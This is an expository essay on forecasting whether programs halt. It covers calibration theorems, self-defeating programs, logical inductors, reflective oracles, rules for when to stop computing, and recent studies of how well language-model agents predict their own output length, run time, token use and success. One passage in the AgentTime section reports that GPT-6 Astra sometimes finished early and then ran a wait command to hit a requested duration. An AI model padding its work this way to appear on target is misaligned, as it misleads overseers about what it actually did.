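Fixing the list of problems in advance makes it harder to count only the successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) chose 68 open problems in advance and allowed each AI model $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. By the end of October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 as solved by anyone, with or without AI. The success rate on the same problems is 3% or 25%, depending on the budget, the deadline and who is allowed to try, so a forecast must specify all three before anyone can score it.

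### Whether calibration can be guaranteed

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a forecaster who obeys the probability axioms must expect to be calibrated. Each day, the forecaster states a probability and then learns the outcome. We pick a test set by deciding whether to include each question before seeing its outcome. The forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that, if the test set grows forever, the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happen shrinks to 0.

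Each error (the outcome minus the forecast) has an expected value of 0 under the forecaster's own probabilities, given everything seen so far. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. Over v questions, the average error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√v), which is 0.005 for 10,000 questions.

A test set of settled programs breaks the rule on selection, because being settled depends on the outcome. If we included only programs that had halted, the observed share of halting programs would be 100% whatever the forecasts were. Feedback matters because one unsolved problem may determine whether many programs halt. If 1,000 machines all halt or all run forever depending on one conjecture, a forecaster might reasonably give each a probability of 0.5, yet know that the observed share will be 0% or 100%. With feedback, the forecaster would learn the answer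 from the first machine and change the other 999 forecasts. Questions about whether a program halts by a deadline can meet both conditions if we run each program before forecasting the next.

Even then, the theorem is informative only about a forecaster who treats the results as new observations, as a weather forecaster does, because anyone who fully obeyed the axioms would already know the answer to every deadline question.

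Expecting to be calibrated is also no evidence of skill. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane noted that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and be dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. So is a forecaster who is sure that every second program on a list halts. Dawid was troubled that coherent forecasters must give probability 0 to their own miscalibration, and that a forecaster who corrects for a bad record breaks the rules of coherence. He concluded that people should treat their probabilities as tentatively as they would a statistical model, and change them if they stop working.

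*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves in one page that no set of prior beliefs is calibrated on every possible sequence. The proof makes each event's probability depend on its forecast. If the forecast is x, the event happens with probability x + ½ when x is at most ½, and 1 − x otherwise. Events forecast at 30% then happen 80% of the time, and events forecast at 70% happen 30% of the time.

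For any forecaster that is a deterministic program, we can build a sequence of programs on which its forecasts are miscalibrated. The nth program runs a copy of the forecaster to get its credence that the nth program will halt by the deadline, then halts if that credence is below ½ and loops forever otherwise. If the deadline leaves enough time for this, every program given a credence below ½ halts by the deadline and the rest never halt. This shows that no method can guarantee calibration on every list. It does not show that forecasts about the six-state machines will be miscalibrated, because nobody designed those machines to defeat a forecaster.

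Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, for any sequence of outcomes.

A simpler method that Foster published a year later shows why this is possible. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and records how often the programs given each value halt. If some value matches its record exactly or hasn't been used yet, the forecaster states that value. Otherwise, 0 has been too low and 1 too high, so there must be two neighbouring values, say 0.4 and 0.5, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks between them at random. If the program halts, that improves the record for 0.5 or worsens the one for 0.4, depending on which was picked, and if it doesn't halt, the reverse is true.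 With the right odds, the expected improvement and worsening nearly cancel in both cases, so the errors stay within about the gap between neighbouring values.

This forecaster relies only on past outcomes, so it works for predicting whether a program halts by a deadline but not whether it ever halts. It never reads a program, so a good reliability table is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the programs, unless the forecasts also score better than the base rate. The method depends on keeping the random choice secret until the outcome is fixed. If the random numbers come from an ordinary generator and the next program contains a copy of the generator's starting value, that program can compute the forecast in advance and do the opposite.

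## Agents that predict their own computations

An agent that plans its work has to predict its own computations, including whether a search will finish and how long it will take. This is harder than predicting a separate program, because the prediction is part of the computation and can change what the agent does next.

### A program that defies its forecaster

Suppose F is a fixed program that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and outputs a credence that the program halts. Anyone who knows F's code can write a program D that, like those in the last section, does the opposite of what F predicts. D runs F on D's own text, halts if the credence is below 1/2, and loops forever otherwise.

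D needs a copy of its own text. This isn't circular, because Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can always obtain its own text. One way is to store a template of the program with a single gap, then fill the gap with a copy of the template.

The program D runs the forecaster F to estimate the probability that D will halt, then does whichever F rated less likely. If F outputs 0.3, D halts, and if F outputs 0.9, D runs forever. F's best output is exactly 1/2, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693. Someone who had never read D could get the same scores by answering 1/2. Giving F more computing time doesn't help, because D waits for F's output.

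Other forecasters can predict D correctly. Anyone who runs F on D's text and reads the output knows what D will do. We could build this check into a second forecaster, G, which would be right about D, but a programmer could then write another program for which G's forecast is wrong.

The argument requires F to be fixed, known to the programmer and certain to answer. If F never answers, D runs forever and F has made no false forecast. A decider that returns "unknown" avoids error similarly. If F revises its credences over time, D can contradict only F's credence at one moment, and F can still reach the right answer later. If F chooses its answer with secret coin flips, as Foster's forecaster does, D can't compute that answer in advance.

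### Why an agent cannot run ahead of itself

An agent might try to predict its own decision by simulating itself. Suppose its run takes t steps and includes a complete step-by-step simulation of that same run. The simulation takes at least t steps, and using the result takes at least one more, so t would have to be at least t + 1, which is impossible. In practice, the simulated agent would start its own simulation, which would start another, and none of them would finish.

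There is no general shortcut for predicting whether a program halts within t steps either. Suppose a program Q could always do this in only t/2 steps. For some large t, we could write a program that runs Q on its own code, then loops forever if Q outputs "yes" and halts at once if Q outputs "no". After a "no", it would halt soon after step t/2, which is within the limit. Q would be wrong either way, so no such program exists.

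An agent can still prove particular facts about itself. If its code contains a timer that stops everything after an hour, the agent can be sure, without simulating anything, that it will halt within the hour.

Two agents that try to predict each other have the same problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) discusses Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs, and each runs the other's code to find out what it will choose, both loop forever. Even a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would not help, because the players would be using the device, and it could not in general predict programs that use it.

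### Prices for statements about prices

A logical inductor keeps revising its credences, which are market prices that no efficient trader can exploit. We can still try to make its predictions wrong one day at a time, using a fixed number p between 0 and 1. Program n calculates the inductor's price on day n for the statement "program n halts", then halts if that price is below p and loops forever otherwise.

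Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of statement n on day n tends to p as n grows. Suppose p is 0.8. If the price on day n is 0.7, program n halts, so a trader who bought a share for 70 cents eventually receives $1. If the price is 0.9, the program runs forever, and a trader who sold a share for 90 cents keeps the money. A trader could therefore exploit the market if prices were at least a fixed distance from 0.8 on infinitely many days.

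The price therefore ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. The traders' orders must change gradually with the price, so no trader can switch from buying to selling exactly at 0.8. Although each program either halts or doesn't, the price behaves like a reasonable estimate of a frequency, because the share of the first n programs that halt keeps returning to values close to 0.8 as n grows.

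With p = 1/2, the prices tend to 1/2 and the Brier score tends to 0.25, the best that F could do against D. But the price on day n takes finite time to calculate, so the deductive process eventually proves whether program n halts, and later prices for the statement that it halts tend to 0 or 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove two theorems about how an inductor's prices today relate to its prices on a later day. Both concern an infinite list of statements that a fast program generates. The first is that, as n grows, the price of statement n on day n approaches the inductor's expectation, on that day, of the statement's later price. This is the counterpart of the rule that the expected change in our credence from running a program is zero.

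The second theorem, called self-trust, concerns what the inductor would believe if it learned that its later price was going to be high. Let φ be a statement, and let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price of φ is at most p, rises steadily as the price goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 above that. Then, approximately,

E(1_φ × w) ≥ p × E(w),

where E is the inductor's expectation today and 1_φ is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Dividing by E(w) shows that, given a later price above p, today's credence in φ is at least about p. Suppose an inductor gives a machine a 0.4 chance of halting. If we ask for its credence given that its price will later exceed 0.95, the answer will be at least about 0.95.

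The weight has to rise gradually because a statement can be true exactly when its later price is low. Let φ be "the later price of φ is below 0.5". If we learn that the later price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so today's credence should be 0, but a sharp cutoff at 0.5 would require a credence of at least 0.5. If we learn only that the later price is very close to 0.5, a credence of about 0.5 is sensible. The inductor therefore trusts its later prices in general, but when it learns the exact later price of a statement about that price, it can assign a more accurate credence than the later price itself.

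Like the inductor's halting theorems, all these results hold only in the limit, so we can't use them to work out how soon an inductor will recognise a self-referring pattern.

### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues take a different approach. They imagine an oracle, a device that instantly answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" The machines can flip coins and can call the same oracle themselves, so some of the questions are indirectly about the oracle. If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

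- if the probability is greater than p, it always answers 1, for "yes";
- if the probability is less than p, it always answers 0, for "no";
- if the probability is exactly p, it may choose its answer at random, with any odds.

An oracle that obeys these rules for every such question is called reflective. We can test the rules with a machine M that asks the oracle whether M itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

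If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1. Then x would be 1 and 1 − x would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, so 1 − x would be 1, another contradiction. So x must be 1/2, which means the oracle answers at random with equal odds and M outputs 1 half the time.

If M asks about 0.8 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − x = 0.8. The oracle answers 1 with probability 0.2, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.8, the same value that the inductor's prices approached. We can find this probability without running M by asking the oracle about different values of p until we locate the point where its answers change. M can't contradict our prediction as D contradicted F's, because every call to the oracle gets a fresh random answer.

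Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, using a theorem about fixed points, which are values that a calculation leaves unchanged. They also show that agents that use the oracle to choose their best action play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player chooses heads half the time.

A reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends the rules to machines that may never finish. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever otherwise. The oracle must answer 1 for any p below 0.5 and 0 for any p above 0.8. Between those values its answer is unconstrained, as if the 0.3 probability of running forever could be assigned to either output.

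Suppose a machine runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts, and we query the oracle about this machine with p = 1/2. If the program halts, the oracle must answer 1, but if the program runs forever, the oracle may answer 0 or 1. An answer of 0 would therefore prove that the program never halts, but we can't conclude anything from an answer of 1. Leike and colleagues prove that no method of using the oracle decides halting for every program and every reflective oracle.

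They also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell in general how close an approximation is. At stage k, the program considers tables of answers to the first k questions, runs the machines in those questions for k steps each, and rejects any table that already breaks the rules. The rule "answer 0 until the program halts, then answer 1" converges to the correct answer about halting in the same weak sense.

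In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend these results from two possible outputs to any finite number. The oracle's answers must then imply probabilities that add up to 1 across all the outputs. They prove that a limit-computable oracle still exists and use it to build an agent that is uncertain about its own future actions.

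This agent, called Self-AIXI, uses a model of itself to predict its later moves rather than planning them. At each step, it picks the action with the best expected result given that prediction. For its beliefs to be consistent, its self-model must include the strategy it actually follows as a possibility. Earlier work assumed this without giving a set of strategies for which it holds. Wyeth and colleagues show that it holds for the strategies a machine can compute with a reflective oracle.

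They do not prove that Self-AIXI ends up acting as well as a planning agent, which depends on a further technical condition. They also find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents share an oracle, although the assumption is more reasonable for one agent modelling itself. Since even the best of these oracles is only limit-computable, the result shows that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle but doesn't give a method anyone could run.

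### When to stop computing

An agent with limited time has to decide whether more computation is worth the time. A computation is valuable if its result might lead to a better decision, even if the agent's expected change in credence is zero.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who proposed it independently in 1968. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a theory of how to choose computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

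Suppose we will win a prize for correctly reporting that a program halts, but a false report would cost so much that we report a halt only after seeing it. Our starting credence is h = 0.5, the survival function is t^(−1/2), and the program has run for 10⁴ steps without halting. As we found earlier, our credence that it will ever halt is then 0.0099. If it does halt eventually, the chance that it does so in the next 10⁴ steps is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. The overall chance of a halt in those steps is therefore

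0.0099 × 0.29 = 0.0029.

Leaving aside any value in running still longer, the next 10⁴ steps are worth running only if the prize is at least 1/0.0029, or about 345, times their cost. The required prize depends heavily on the tail:

| Survival function | Credence after 10⁴ steps | Chance of a halt in the next 10⁴ | Prize needed, as a multiple of their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 1,000 steps | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |
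| t^(−1/2) | 0.0099 | 0.0029 | 345 |
| 1/(1 + log₁₀ t) | 0.167 | 0.0095 | 106 |

With the logarithmic tail, the credence in an eventual halt is about 17 times as high as with t^(−1/2), but the chance of a halt in the next 10⁴ steps is only about three times as high. Most of the extra probability is for halts that would come too late to be useful.

We can stop before running all 10⁴ steps. With the t^(−1/2) tail, the chance of halting at each step keeps falling, so the earliest steps have the highest expected return. Suppose the prize is worth 300 times the cost of 10⁴ steps. Running all of them would lose money on average, but running about 3,000 more and then stopping would make money on average. If the prize is worth less than about 202 times that cost, we should stop immediately.

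Looking one step ahead works here because the chance of halting at each step only goes down. Hay and colleagues point out that, in general, a rule based only on the next computation tends to stop too early. For example, suppose we know that a program will either halt at exactly step one million or run forever, with equal odds. Running the first step can't show which, so an agent following this rule never starts. But running all million steps makes sense if the prize for halting is worth more than twice the computing time.

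Hay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much computing is worthwhile. On average, the best policy uses no more computations than

value of perfect information / cost of one computation,

where the value of perfect information is how much better we would expect to do if someone told us the answer for free. With the t^(−1/2) tail and a prize worth 300 times the cost of 10⁴ steps, the limit is about 29,700 further steps. The best policy uses about a tenth of that.

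This limits only the average. Hay and colleagues give an example with two options, one known to succeed half the time and the other equally likely to have a success rate of 1/3 or 2/3. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy is to keep simulating the uncertain option while its counts of successes and failures are nearly equal. The counts could stay nearly equal for any length of time, so the number of simulations has no maximum, although the policy eventually stops with probability 1.

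### How well language models predict their own output length

To use these stopping rules on its own work, an agent must estimate how long a task will take and how likely it is to succeed. Researchers have measured how well language models make these estimates, starting with the length of a single answer. A model generates an answer one token at a time until it produces an end marker, so the number of tokens left measures the time until that computation halts.

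*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which models estimated the length of their answers before writing them. The researchers compared these estimates with the lengths of answers from a separate run. Base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave estimates that were almost uncorrelated with those lengths, even when the prompt included examples with the correct lengths. Fine-tuned models did only slightly better.

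The researchers did much better with probes, small models trained to predict a quantity from a language model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally). *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) likewise concludes that the hidden states contain enough information to predict length. Much of this information is evidently missing from the model's stated estimates.

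In *How Much is Left?* (2026), the probe's estimate of the remaining length jumped when the model wrote a word such as "Wait", which often comes just before it reconsiders. Changing the hidden states along the direction the probe had found also changed the length of the answer. This is evidence that the model's information about the remaining length, or something closely related to it, affects when it stops. But the probe learned from the true lengths, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model could make the same forecast itself.

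### Forecasts of time and tokens

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising text. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and the correlation between its estimates and the true times was 0.55. Two smaller open models typically had smaller errors, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with the true times.

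Garikaparthi also tested 11 pairs of tasks in which the task labelled harder took less time. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two pairs, which suggests that it was judging by how hard each task looked. A model usually isn't told what hardware it is running on, and the same 200 tokens might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. A model that estimates seconds poorly may therefore still be able to predict how much work it will do.

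In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer models on 222 longer tasks, including programming, web research and office work. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, then did the task in a separate run with no time limit. In another experiment, the researchers asked the agents to work for a set time.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error of forecast | Typical error in following a requested time |
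|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times | 1.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times | 1.8 times |

Most forecasts were too high. Sol's were, on average, about three times the actual values on both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error.

GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, although its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. An agent can meet a requested time without forecasting well, by repeatedly checking a clock and stopping when the time is up. If it finishes its work early, it can also wait. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers classified, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait.

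Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long their finished runs had taken. Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07 when it had the full record, and by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues. The accurate answers had come mostly from reading clock times in the record, not from an internal sense of time.

Counting tokens avoids the problem of unknown hardware. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents predict how many tokens they would use to fix real software bugs. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated its own token use.

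Some of this error is unavoidable, because two runs of the same agent on the same bug could differ in total tokens by a factor of up to 30. Even an agent that knew its own habits perfectly would be uncertain if it didn't know the random choices it was about to make. It should forecast a distribution, like the survival function for a randomized solver, because a single number can't show whether it knows how much its runs vary. We would have to check the forecast over many runs.

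### Forecasts of success

Language models usually overestimate how often they will succeed, as did the model that expected to solve about 54 open conjectures and solved nine. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested on 1,140 short Python tasks overestimated its success rate. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the average forecast on one set of computer tasks was 13 percentage points too high for the best-calibrated model and 38 points too high for the worst. On a harder set, the models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, and the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

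Reviewing finished work does not reliably help an agent judge whether it succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after each task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than those from a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work produced the best-calibrated estimates.

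An agent can make useful forecasts of this kind without any knowledge of itself, by recognising which tasks are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates this ability from self-knowledge by comparing runs of different tasks with repeated runs of the same task. Guessing would rank a successful run above a failed one 50% of the time. One untrained Qwen2.5 agent stated higher confidence in the successful run 88% of the time when the two runs were of different tasks, but only 65% of the time when they were of the same task.

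Most of this agent's apparent self-knowledge was therefore knowledge about the tasks. Within a single task, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did, ranking successful runs above failed ones 75% of the time.
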